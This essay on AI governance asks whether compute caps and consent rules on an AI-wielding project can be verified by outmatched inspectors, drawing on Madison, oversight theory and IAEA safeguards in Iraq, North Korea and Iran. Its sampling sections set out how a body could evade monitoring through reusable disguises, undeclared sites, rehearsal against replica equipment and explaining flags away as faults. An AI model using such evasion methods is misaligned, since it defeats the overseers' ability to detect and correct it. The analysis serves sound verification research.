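# Why structural limits on an AI-wielding body still require monitoring to confirm they hold

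## Why a limit does not enforce itself

A structural limit is a fixed constraint on what an organisation can do or hold, such as a ceiling on computing power or a rule that several governments must consent before a system goes into use. It differs from a review of the organisation's decisions. Some AI governance proposals would use such limits to control an AI-wielding body, meaning a public or private organisation whose power rests on AI systems stronger than those its overseers have. The overseers might be inspectors, courts, auditors, outside evaluators or rival states. Limits appeal to people who doubt that any overseer could follow the body's work but think overseers could still count its chips. The standard reply is that someone must do the counting, and that a body able to deceive people reviewing its decisions may also be able to deceive people counting its chips.

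Suppose several democracies pool money and chips in one project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever human experts can. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a similar project, in which member countries have fixed, weighted votes. Suppose also that the founding treaty caps the project's compute (the computing power used to train or run AI), and that major steps need the consent of several members. Eventually, the project's own AI systems write most of its code, design its experiments and draft its reports to the inspectorate. An inspector reading a report on a new training method cannot tell whether the method is safe or whether the report omits something important.

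That inspector is an outmatched overseer, with less technical ability or information than the body under inspection. Such a person seems to have no hope of judging whether everything the project does is safe, lawful and loyal to the mandate. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a similar worry among political scientists, some of whom hold that legislators abdicate when they hand policy to expert officials, because the experts will use what they know to mislead them. Anyone who takes that view of an AI project will expect little from further reporting and may see hard limits as the only option left. An inspector can compare a total with a ceiling without understanding a training method. The comparison can serve as a tripwire, a narrow test that both sides agree on beforehand and whose failure signals a breach.

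### Noticing, attributing, answering

A cap written into a treaty does not by itself stop the chips from running when a project exceeds it. Enforcing the cap takes three steps. First, somebody has to notice the breach, which is hard because chips on a forbidden job look much like chips on a permitted one, and the project writes its own logs. Second, somebody has to determine what happened and who was responsible. An inspector who finds a total 4% above the cap must decide whether the cause is cheating, a faulty meter or an honest disagreement about what the cap counts, and in a joint project must also work out whose staff were responsible. Third, somebody with both the power and a reason to act has to respond. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, a breach meets a response only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

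When an overseer has trouble noticing violations or attributing them, the result is a verification gap, the difference between what a rule requires and what the overseer can confirm. Answering a violation can fail even where there is no gap. The Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, relied on the states' good faith to raise the money that Congress asked for. Mittal, Rakove and Weingast (2010) recount in *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences* that the shortfall was plain by 1780, before the last state had ratified. Congress knew about it but had no means to compel a state to pay or to punish one that didn't.

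Modern legislatures face a milder form of this problem. Hall and Miler (2008) observe that procedural and statutory controls on federal agencies reduce the need for members of Congress to step in but do not remove it, and that the controls sometimes work only because a legislator steps in.

### Parchment barriers

James Madison, a leading designer of the constitution that replaced the Articles, argued in *The Federalist 48* (1788) that it was not enough to mark the boundaries of the legislative, executive and judicial departments precisely in a constitution and then trust "these parchment barriers". Most of the American states had done more or less that. Madison thought the results were poor and offered two states as evidence.

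Virginia's constitution declared the three departments of government separate. Thomas Jefferson, who had governed the state, reported that the judges and the executive still depended on the legislature for their pay, and that some of them depended on it to stay in office. If the legislature took over their work, they were unlikely to resist and could not have resisted effectively. An inspectorate that depends on the body it inspects for its budget or building passes is in much the same position.

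Pennsylvania's council of censors met in 1783 and 1784 to check whether the legislature and executive had stayed within the constitution. It found that the legislature had passed a great many laws without first printing the bills for the public, a step the constitution required. The legislature had also violated trial by jury, changed the judges' salaries, which the constitution fixed, and decided cases that belonged to the courts. Both sides in the council accepted most of these facts.

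This is a better result for narrow limits than Madison's conclusion suggests. Whether a printer issued a bill before the vote is a yes-or-no matter, and a salary is a number, so people who disagreed about politics could agree that the legislature had broken these rules. But the council was reviewing past violations, and it was not outmatched, since its members could read a statute as well as the people who had passed it.

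Pennsylvania's executive also broke the constitution often, and Madison attributed this partly to its size. It was a council of many members who bore no individual responsibility for its acts and drew confidence from one another, so it risked unauthorised measures more freely than one person would have. Spreading authority over many governing parties to restrain an AI project can create the same problem, because the parties can watch one another but each can also avoid responsibility for what the group does.

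The same essay makes a good argument for narrow limits. Madison held that the executive's powers in a republic were confined and simple, and that clear landmarks bounded the judiciary, so any attempt by either to usurp power would be obvious. The legislature's powers were broad and hard to bound, so it could hide its encroachments under "complicated and indirect measures". By that reasoning, a compute cap makes an AI project less like the legislature and more like the executive, because a breach becomes simple enough to notice, though only for someone who can see where it happens.

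Five days later, in *The Federalist 51*, Madison proposed giving each department the constitutional means to resist the others and its members a personal motive to use them. Each officeholder's private interest would then protect the public's rights. He also wanted the departments to have as little say as possible in one another's appointments and pay. Under this scheme, rivals take the place of an inspector. A president, for example, defends presidential powers because he would be worse off without them. In the joint AI project, the member governments would be the rivals, each with a reason to watch for cheating by its partners.

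Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, finds two gaps in Madison's scheme. First, Madison never explained why officials would care about the power of their institution when, in a democracy, they succeed by achieving policy goals, often with the help of the other branches. Levinson judges that rivalry between the branches has failed to protect the separation of powers in the way Madison seems to have envisioned. Governments in a joint AI project could likewise collude if all of them stood to gain from exceeding the cap. Second, rivals restrain one another only while the arrangement that made them rivals survives, and Madison did not say why structural rules should hold any better than the declarations of rights he had dismissed as parchment.

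The Articles of Confederation illustrate the second point. An amendment needed the approval of every state, which is about as strict as a consent rule can be, and every proposed reform failed under it. Reformers eventually stopped trying to satisfy the rule and wrote a new constitution, which they put to popularly elected conventions under a different ratification rule.

Levinson's *Parchment and Politics* also argues that political systems may entrench their decision-making structures more deeply than any particular policy. If so, a structural limit could well outlast a promise of good behaviour. This durability helps against open repeal, but it helps less when a body leaves the limit formally in place and quietly exceeds it.

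### Limits that hold without an inspector

Some limits on rulers last without a higher authority to enforce them. Weingast (1997) offers a theory of how this happens in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, which treats the policing of officials as a coordination problem among citizens. A limit is self-enforcing when officials find it in their own interest to respect it.

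Leeson and Suarez (2016), in *An economic analysis of Magna Carta*, explain that a ruler can usually defeat any one group of citizens but perhaps not all of them together, so no group will rebel unless it expects enough others to join. A clear public limit helps create that expectation, because everyone knows which act breaches it and knows that the others know. In a letter of October 1788 that Levinson quotes, Madison likewise allowed that a bill of rights could serve as "a signal for rousing & uniting the superior force of the community".

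A small example shows how the mechanism works and where it is fragile. *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast, 2005) begins with a society of one sovereign and two citizens, which I use here with invented numbers. The sovereign can seize 3 units of wealth from each citizen, and resisting costs a citizen 1 unit. If both resist, the sovereign falls and the seizure fails. If only one resists, the seizure goes ahead and the resister loses 4 units in total. Let q be the probability that one citizen assigns to the other resisting. Resisting then costs 1 + 3(1 − q) on average, while not resisting costs 3, so resisting is better whenever q exceeds one third. If both citizens can see the seizure and both regard it as a breach, each can expect the other to resist, and a sovereign who knows this leaves their property alone even without an inspector.

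If each citizen recognises the seizure as a breach only with probability v, independently of the other, then both recognise it and can act together 81% of the time at v = 0.9 and 25% of the time at v = 0.5. At v = 0.3 nobody acts, even a citizen who recognises the breach, because the chance that the other has recognised it too is below the one-third threshold for acting.

Scholars in this tradition openly say that people must be able to recognize breaches. Leeson and Suarez give three conditions for a self-enforcing constitution. Its limits must be clear and public, so that breaches become common knowledge; ruler and citizens must both gain from the bargain; and the bargain must serve every group whose help a successful rebellion would need. They test these conditions on Magna Carta, the charter of limits that King John accepted in 1215 and had disregarded within 90 days. By their reading,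 the original charter failed the test, while the reissued version, which culminated in the charter of 1225, passed and lasted. They do not offer this single case as a complete history. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, similarly want a constitution to supply focal points around which citizens can coordinate against transgressions. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, add that collective punishment needs a shared scheme for deciding which acts are punishable and an institution that can state what the scheme contains.

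So the theory still relies on monitoring by citizens, which takes them almost no effort because a breach affects them directly, as when the ruler takes their land or jails their neighbour. By contrast, a forbidden training run has no particular victim. It takes place inside a building, and outsiders who heard about it might well disagree about whether the rules forbade it.

A rival account avoids part of this difficulty. *The Administrative Foundations of Self-Enforcing Constitutions* observes that constitutional rules often have no effect on the rule of law, and argues that the real constraint on a ruler comes from the administrators needed to carry out policy. Because they work inside the government, they can see a breach and refuse to take part in it. This account is harder to apply to an AI-wielding body, because the more of the work its AI systems do, the fewer people are in a position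 to notice a breach or refuse.

### Patrols and alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) gave the two ways of noticing a breach their usual names, police-patrol and fire-alarm oversight. In police-patrol oversight, the overseer examines a sample of an agency's activity on its own initiative. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up procedures that let affected people complain, sue or demand documents, and it acts when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress generally prefers fire alarms, and for good reason. Patrols spend effort on agencies that are doing nothing wrong and can miss harm outside the sample, while alarms require little work from Congress and come from the people harmed.

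Alarms also seem to help an overseer who has less expertise than those being overseen. In a companion article, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) reject the assumption that legislators without expertise cannot learn what experts are doing, because legislators can use alarms to form reasoned judgements about what the experts did. People who raise alarms have their own interests, so their reports deserve more trust when they must give something up to raise the alarm or when they face a penalty for a false report.

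Oversight that relies on complaints works poorly for a compute cap. People living downstream can complain when a factory poisons their river, but a project that trains a model 20% larger than the treaty allows has no obvious victims until the model does something harmful. The people most likely to report it are employees, or perhaps a member government that feels shut out. An overseer of AI therefore has to inspect regularly to find violations that nobody reports.

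### A patrol with numbers

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft about agreements between rival states, describes how an inspector might monitor AI chips. Devices on a data centre's network cables capture all the traffic. The operator keeps the data and gives the inspector only hashes, short cryptographic fingerprints that commit the operator to the contents without revealing them. Later the inspector picks a small random sample of the fingerprints. The operator must then feed the matching data into a sealed computing environment, which returns only an answer in a format both sides have agreed on.

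Checking a small random sample of activity can be enough to detect violations. In a made-up example, a body runs one million workloads (jobs on AI chips, such as a training run or answering a request) in a month, and 300 of them break the rules. The overseer examines a random 1% of the workloads. The sample misses any one forbidden workload with probability 0.99 and misses all 300 with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The overseer therefore has about a 95% chance of catching at least one.

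That figure assumes that the overseer recognizes every forbidden workload it examines. Coverage, c, is the chance that a violation leaves a trace somewhere the overseer looks, here 1% for each forbidden workload. Recognition, r, is the chance that an overseer who examines the trace identifies it as a violation. The chance of catching at least one of n violations is 1 − (1 − cr)ⁿ. If the body disguises its forbidden workloads well enough to reduce recognition to 10%, the chance of catching at least one of 300 falls from 95% to 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. Getting back to 95% would take a sample ten times as large.

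Even 26% is too high for an outmatched overseer, because it treats the 300 workloads as 300 separate chances to see through the disguise. A capable body would find one good disguise and use it every time, so an overseer that misses the first disguised workload will usually miss the next for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the overseer can see through that disguise at all, however many times it tries. The chance of a catch is then 10% of the 95% chance that the sample includes a disguised workload, or about 9.5%. Examining every workload would raise it only to 10%.

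If the body moves forbidden work to a site the overseer does not know about, sampling cannot catch it, no matter how often or how skillfully the overseer samples. Sampling tests only the activity that the body reports to its overseer. Finding undeclared activity requires an informant or some other method of discovery.

A limit on a single total, such as the number of operations used to train a model, is easy to check. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that such totals will be insufficient against covert development, because they reveal little about whether a body has trained an unreported model or put an approved one to a banned use. The draft therefore proposes collecting evidence that can identify every forward pass (a single run of data through a model). This evidence can support many more rules, but deciding whether one request in a million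 served a banned purpose takes judgement about content, which the overseer already had too little of.

### Penalties and false alarms

An overseer does not need to catch every breach if cheating is a bad bet. The same draft takes its test for this from Aumann and Lindell, whose work in cryptography describes a "covert adversary", a party that will cheat but only if it expects to stay hidden. Such a party keeps to the rules when

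chance of detection × cost of exposure > expected gain from cheating.

Applied to the illustration, the condition shows how heavy the penalty must be.

| Situation | Chance of at least one catch | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Known site, perfect recognition | 95% | 1.05 times the gain |
| Known site, 10% recognition, each workload a fresh chance | 26% | 3.9 times the gain |
| Known site, 10% recognition, one disguise for all | 9.5% | 10.5 times the gain |
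| Unknown site | 0% | no penalty is enough |

Covert evasion is harder than this may suggest, because the adversary has to stay hidden every time, while an inspectorate needs to catch it only once and can combine several methods of detection. However, according to the draft, a body can also build a replica of the monitoring equipment and practice evading it in private until it succeeds.

The other two terms in the condition, the gain from cheating and the penalty for exposure, can also change. Leeson and Suarez point out that a ruler under very severe restrictions may prefer to break them and risk being overthrown. Similarly, a very tight compute cap would raise the gain from cheating and so require better detection than a loose one. The penalty for exposure depends on somebody's ability to impose it. Forethought takes seriously the possibility that the first AGI project would gain a large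 enough lead to become a de facto world government. A body in that position would face almost no penalty, so detecting its violations would have almost no value, and checks have to work before it gets there.

False alarms also weaken detection. In the earlier example of 10,000 workloads sampled from a million, a check that wrongly flags one lawful workload in every thousand gives the overseer about 10 false alarms. With perfect recognition, the overseer also gets about 3 true ones, so 3 flags in 13 are real. With 10% recognition, it gets 0.3 true ones on average and about 97% of its flags are false, so the body can dismiss each flag as a malfunction and nearly always be right.

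*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats attribution as an open problem. A fingerprint that fails to match may mean cheating, or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit in memory, and the inspector cannot tell which from the mismatch alone. The agreement collapses if the inspector treats every fault as a violation, but the body has little to fear if it can explain every violation as a fault. The draft proposes testing the system until both sides know its typical errors, and agreeing beforehand on a series of increasingly full disclosures that must end in a finding of either error or malice. Resolving every mismatch would be a daunting task, because the draft envisages screening millions of workloads a day, and one false flag per thousand would produce a thousand cases to explain for every million workloads.

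An overseer who fears raising a false alarm may wait for stronger evidence. The University of Chicago's *When oversight is contested, citizens are less likely to hold incumbents accountable*, an account of research by Gulotty and Luo, describes the harm this does. When honest overseers grow cautious and criticise less, a larger share of the criticism citizens hear comes from malicious overseers, and citizens learn to doubt all of it. A real breach can therefore go unanswered even when an overseer has correctly noticed it.

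### What a narrow check might change

The case for structural limits rests on the expectation that violations will be easier to recognize. An inspector who could never judge a training method may still be able to read a meter, and a test that both sides agreed on beforehand leaves less room for argument when the body fails it. That expectation is reasonable, but even a perfect meter in one building does not measure the building next door, so a narrower test does not extend monitoring to more sites. It also gives the body a precise target, and the body may find it easier to pass the test than to respect the limit the test stands for.

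An outmatched overseer that checks one narrow thing, instead of judging a body's overall conduct, may shrink the verification gap. Or it may only move the difficulty from understanding the body's decisions to finding its undeclared activity and trusting the instrument used for the check. Telling which happened requires evidence from cases where overseers have tried this, including who they were, what they checked, what they found, and what they missed that came to light some other way.

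## Nuclear safeguards: checking declared sites and missing hidden ones

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has spent more than fifty years checking whether sovereign states keep to a narrow limit. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, every member except five recognised nuclear powers promises not to build nuclear weapons and to let the agency check its nuclear material. In these checks, called safeguards, inspectors mainly check whether the uranium and plutonium a government has reported are still where it reported them, and do not judge whether the government is trustworthy.

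A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or uranium with a high share of the isotope U-235. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a chemical process called reprocessing separates it out. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% U-235, and enrichment raises that share to 3–5% for most power reactors and to about 90% for a weapon. A state without either material cannot build a bomb, whatever its technical skill, so inspectors can count material instead of trying to judge the state's intentions.

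### A missing bomb's worth, in time

Inspectors counting nuclear material need a threshold for how much missing material matters and a deadline for detecting the loss. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary calls the threshold a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount that could be enough for a state to make one nuclear explosive. The glossary also estimates how long a state would take to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb if it had already prepared everything else. The 2001 edition sets matching goals for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion, meaning the removal of material from peaceful use.

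| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert into bomb parts | Goal for noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium, or unused uranium enriched to 20% or more | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of U-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from most compounds | One month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of U-235 | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of U-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

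Even if monthly inspections took place on schedule, a fully prepared state that held highly enriched uranium metal could finish the parts for a weapon before the next one.

States send the agency accounting reports, and inspectors compare these with the operator's records and with the material itself. They count and weigh items, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. They use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. The agency assumes that a state diverting material will try to hide the diversion, perhaps by falsifying records, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrowing material from another site for the day of the inspection.

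Inspectors usually measure only a sample. The 2001 glossary sets detection probabilities of 90% ("high") and 20% ("low") for planning these samples. Suppose a store holds 500 cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium, and a state takes 8 kg by swapping four cans for dummies. An inspector who tests a random fraction f of the cans misses all four dummies with a probability of about (1 − f)⁴. The inspector must therefore test about 219 cans for a 90% chance of detecting the swap, or about 27 for a 20% chance.

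Plants that handle liquids and powders are harder, because nobody can count a solution. Inspectors there work out the material unaccounted for:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Even when no plutonium is missing, measurement error creates a difference between the amount a plant should hold and the amount inspectors measure. Suppose a plant handles 1,000 kg of plutonium a year and the combined error has a standard deviation of 10 kg. The IAEA usually keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less, so here it would raise an alarm only if the difference exceeded 16.4 kg. If the state took 8 kg, about one bomb's worth, the chance of an alarm would be about 20%. The state would have to take 29 kg, more than three bombs' worth, for the chance to reach 90%. Counting plutonium is much easier than judging a government's intentions, but at a large plant the count alone can miss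 a bomb's worth, which is one reason inspectors also use seals and cameras.

### Iraq: accurate inspections of the wrong buildings

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and later declared research reactors and their fuel at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre near Baghdad. Inspectors went there about twice a year and found the fuel where Iraq had reported it, including in November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait.

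Iraq was meanwhile enriching uranium in secret. It relied mainly on calutrons, machines that send a beam of uranium ions through a magnetic field, where the lighter U-235 ions follow a tighter curve and land in a separate collector. The United States had used calutrons to make material for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned them as inefficient, so few people were looking for them. Iraq developed its calutrons partly at Tuwaitha itself and built a production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Routine inspections covered only agreed points in declared facilities, so an inspector at Tuwaitha could do the job correctly and learn nothing about the enrichment programme nearby.

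Until 1992, the reporting rules also let a state spend years building a new plant without telling anyone. The state had to send design information only 180 days before nuclear material went in, according to the 2022 glossary.

The programme came to light only because Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to disclose its nuclear activities and gave inspectors far wider powers of access. Iraq left the enrichment work out of its first declarations. Inspectors visited Tarmiya in May but could not work out what the plant had been for. A defector then described the calutrons to American officials, and in late June inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away from a military site at Fallujah while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. Iraq admitted the programme in early July.

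Before the war, inspections did not cover the hidden plants. In May 1991 inspectors visited Tarmiya but did not recognise it as a calutron plant. Calutrons were old technology and the inspectors were capable professionals, but they lacked the necessary information until an informant supplied it.

The declared fuel was at risk even though inspectors had found nothing wrong. In 1995 Iraq admitted that after invading Kuwait it had started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the safeguarded reactor fuel and make one bomb within months. Inspectors correctly found the fuel still in place in November, but they visited only every six months and might have come too late to catch its removal. Allied bombing in January 1991 stopped the work.

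Still, counting the declared fuel probably did some good. While inspectors were watching the fuel, Iraq took the slower and much more expensive calutron route, and by the time of the war it had not made enough enriched uranium for a weapon. Checks on declared activity can make cheating slower and more expensive, even when inspectors don't detect the cheating that has moved elsewhere.

### North Korea: a few samples and thirteen years

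A narrow check caught an apparent lie by North Korea. The country's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and its first declaration listed about 90 grams of separated plutonium. It said it had produced the plutonium in a single operation in 1990, from damaged fuel rods at its Yongbyon nuclear centre.

Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the plant's equipment and took samples of plutonium and waste. Plutonium contains some Pu-241, an isotope that decays into americium with a half-life of 14.35 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the plutonium was reprocessed. After t years the share of the Pu-241 that has decayed is 1 − 2^(−t/14.35), or about 4.7% after one year, 9.2% after two and 13.5% after three. The samples pointed to at least three operations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991, whereas plutonium from a single operation should all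 have given the same date. The plutonium also did not match the waste that should have come from the same fuel.

The agency could not tell from the mismatch whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or enough for a bomb. American satellite photographs showed what seemed to be two undeclared waste sites, one of them disguised, where further samples might have answered the question. In February 1993 the agency's director general, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection, which a safeguards agreement allows when routine access is not enough. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the agency's Board of Governors, the member states that supervise its work, found North Korea in breach and referred the case to the Security Council.

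The Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it unloaded some 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting inspectors set aside the ones that could have revealed the reactor's history. An agreement with the United States that October froze the plants at Yongbyon under agency monitoring and postponed the question of past plutonium production. The freeze at Yongbyon held for eight years, so the response had some value. The agreement collapsed in 2002 amid American accusations of a separate enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006, more than thirteen years after the Board's finding.

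The agency managed the first of enforcement's three steps quickly and the second fairly well. There was little doubt about who was responsible. The third was up to governments, which had to weigh the risk of war on the Korean peninsula and chose to bargain.

The episode is good evidence for narrow checks, but it may overstate how well they would work against an AI-wielding body. The inspectors had better science than North Korea, which seems not to have expected their laboratories to reconstruct a history from the samples. A body with stronger AI systems than its inspectors might have known about the americium clock and declared a history to match it.

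### Iran: an exact figure that went stale

A 2015 agreement with six powers capped Iran's uranium enrichment at 3.67% and its stock of enriched uranium at 300 kg, measured as a uranium compound. The United States left the agreement in 2018. When Iran exceeded both limits in July 2019, inspectors confirmed it within days, but nobody brought Iran back under the caps. Iran later enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade, while inspectors measured its growing stock. The NPT sets no ceiling on enrichment, so a state can pass every check for missing material while moving close to a bomb.

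On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for years of failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The inspectors stopped work and left. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) puts Iran's stock of enriched uranium when the attacks began at 9,874.9 kg, of which 440.9 kg was enriched up to 60%.

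On the eve of the war, inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that 60% material and estimated the other 8 kg from operating records. At 60% enrichment, 8 kg contains at most 4.8 kg of U-235, which is less than a fifth of a significant quantity and so a fraction of the material for one bomb. The whole 440.9 kg contains up to about 265 kg, or more than ten significant quantities.

A year later it was the entire stock. According to the same report, the agency cannot determine the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium, or whether enrichment has stopped. It has been unable to observe Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021 and cannot say how many centrifuges (the spinning machines that enrich uranium) there are. In commercial satellite images, it saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched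 to 20% and 60%, but the images did not show what, if anything, the vehicles carried.

Little had improved by November 2026. The Associated Press (2026), in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, noted that the agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of such material. Seventeen of those checks had been missed. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The danger is lowest there because the reactor runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%.

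The distinction between declared and undeclared activity is not always clear. On the day of the Board's finding, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. The plant is on the agency's list of 22 declared facilities, but the agency said in its November report that it knew neither the plant's exact location nor whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

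Iran blames the loss of access on the attacks. It told the agency in February 2026 that aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and new American and Israeli strikes began later that month. The agency says a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board in November that no technical obstacle kept the inspectors out. Iran may be hiding material, or it may be withholding access to gain leverage in negotiations or because it fears inspectors would identify targets for further strikes. Without access, the agency cannot determine which explanation is correct. It has not found that Iran diverted the uranium, but it cannot rule this out.

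The Board was slow to act on its own finding. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by the same four countries on 10 September, lists five meetings from June 2025 to June 2026 at which the Board could have reported the breach to the Security Council but delayed to give Iran more time. The four countries proposed a resolution to make the report and said of the agency's staff, "They have done their job – it's time that the Board do the same." One of the four, the United States, had also joined Israel in bombing the sites, a far harsher step than a report to the Security Council. The bombing ended the monitoring that had produced the figure of 440.9 kg.

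### From counting material to judging a state

The failure in Iraq led the agency to change what it looks for. In 1992 its Board asked states to report a new facility as soon as they decide to build it. In 1993 the agency began Programme 93+2, reforms meant to check that a state's declaration was both correct and complete. Existing agreements allowed some of the new methods, such as testing dust for nuclear traces at places inspectors already visited. Others needed new consent from states, and for these the agency adopted the Model Additional Protocol in 1997.

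In addition to its nuclear material, a state that accepts the protocol reports on activities such as uranium mining, fuel-cycle research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material. Analysts in Vienna combine the inspectors' findings with satellite images, trade data and published research to map the routes by which the state could obtain enough material for a bomb. One route in the 2022 glossary starts with fuel diverted from a declared store, continues with secret reprocessing at a declared plant and ends at a hidden site that turns the plutonium into metal.

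If the agency finds no sign that a state has diverted nuclear material, misused declared plants or carried out undeclared nuclear activity anywhere in the country, it can conclude that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The agency calls this the "broader conclusion".

The protocol was in one respect an admission that narrow checks had failed, since no improvement in counting fuel at Tuwaitha would have found Tarmiya. But it widened where inspectors look much more than what they look for, which is still nuclear material and the equipment that makes it. The glossary specifies that mapping routes involves no judgement about whether a state intends to follow any of them. Judging a state's overall conduct would mean deciding whether its foreign policy was peaceful or its generals loyal, and the IAEA has no mandate to do that. The reform is therefore evidence that a check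 on declared sites needs a search for hidden ones, but much weaker evidence that overseers must judge everything a body does.

The search for undeclared sites gives a less certain result than checks on declared material. For a store of plutonium cans, the agency can calculate a 90% chance of noticing a theft. Nobody can calculate the same figure for a plant the agency doesn't know exists, so the broader conclusion rests on finding no indications of undeclared activity, and according to the glossary, absolute assurance is impossible. Once the agency has drawn the broader conclusion for a state, it may also inspect certain facilities less intensively. This saves effort if the conclusion is right, but if the state has fooled the analysts, its declared material also faces weaker checks.

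A state with something to hide can also refuse the protocol or stop applying it. Iran stopped applying its protocol in February 2021, and in the June 2026 report the agency said that without it there could be no credible assurance about undeclared activity. Syria had never brought a protocol into force when Israel bombed a building in its eastern desert in 2007. In September 2026, Al-Monitor (2026) reported the agency's finding that Syria's former rulers had failed to declare a reactor, a fuel plant and a fuel store. The finding came nineteen years after the bombing, once a new government had supplied the missing reports.

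Some searching, such as by satellite, needs no consent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites the agency's routine use of satellite images as a precedent for finding undeclared data centres. In Iran, the images have been useful for counting vehicles and damaged buildings, which helps inspectors decide where to go next but doesn't replace a visit.

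### What a closer look costs

More access would have helped in all of these cases, but governments had reasons to refuse it besides hiding violations. In 2026 Iran complained to the agency about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that nobody should disclose or exploit what inspectors learn. The complaint is convenient for Iran, but a state that expects air raids has an obvious reason to worry about inspectors who record where things are.

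The same worry about spying helped to limit the first nuclear test ban. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit the site of a suspicious tremor, and each visit also gave them an opportunity to spy.

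Invented numbers can illustrate how much four extra visits would have improved detection. Suppose seismographs record 20 ambiguous tremors a year, inspectors choose among them at random, and a visit always reveals whether the tremor was a secret test. If one tremor is a test, three visits catch it 15% of the time and seven catch it 35% of the time. If four are tests, the chance of catching at least one is 51% with three visits and 85% with seven. Seven visits would therefore have strongly deterred repeated testing but only weakly deterred a single test. Seismologists could not say whether that justified allowing four more foreign inspection teams onto Soviet soil, and Daley describes both three and seven as political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept.

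The two sides also disagreed over inspection procedures and treaty language, and they never resolved these differences. In effect, they narrowed the ban to tests they could agree on how to monitor. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where detection from a distance was easier, but left underground testing legal.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, two political scientists, use this difficulty to explain why arms control is rare. As Daley presents their argument, a state will accept a limit only if it can see enough to be confident that its rival is complying. But the access this requires can also reveal weaknesses the rival could exploit in a later crisis or war. A deal is possible only if the least access that satisfies one side is no more than the most the other can safely allow. In 1963 the least was seven inspections and the most was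 three. The conflict is worst where a state cannot monitor its rival from outside and where forbidden and permitted work go on in the same building.

The gap between those two amounts depends partly on the technology. Daley draws on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that contrasts missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed in place and easy to recognise from above. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector checking which may see valuable trade secrets. This is partly why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection regime, although disputes over export controls and biodefence also contributed to the failure of the negotiations.

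Weak oversight is common in arms control. Uppsala University (2026) reported that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight. The IAEA's count of nuclear material is a comparatively small burden for most states. The weight of fuel in a civilian reactor reveals almost nothing about a country's army, which may be part of why so many governments accept the count.

Daley applies the argument to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of computing on covered chips, and undeclared runs of that size would be illegal. A joint technical body would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for access when they did not match. Large training runs are somewhat like silos because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of power, but the chips are rather like fermenters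 because they may also serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor checking the size of a run could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

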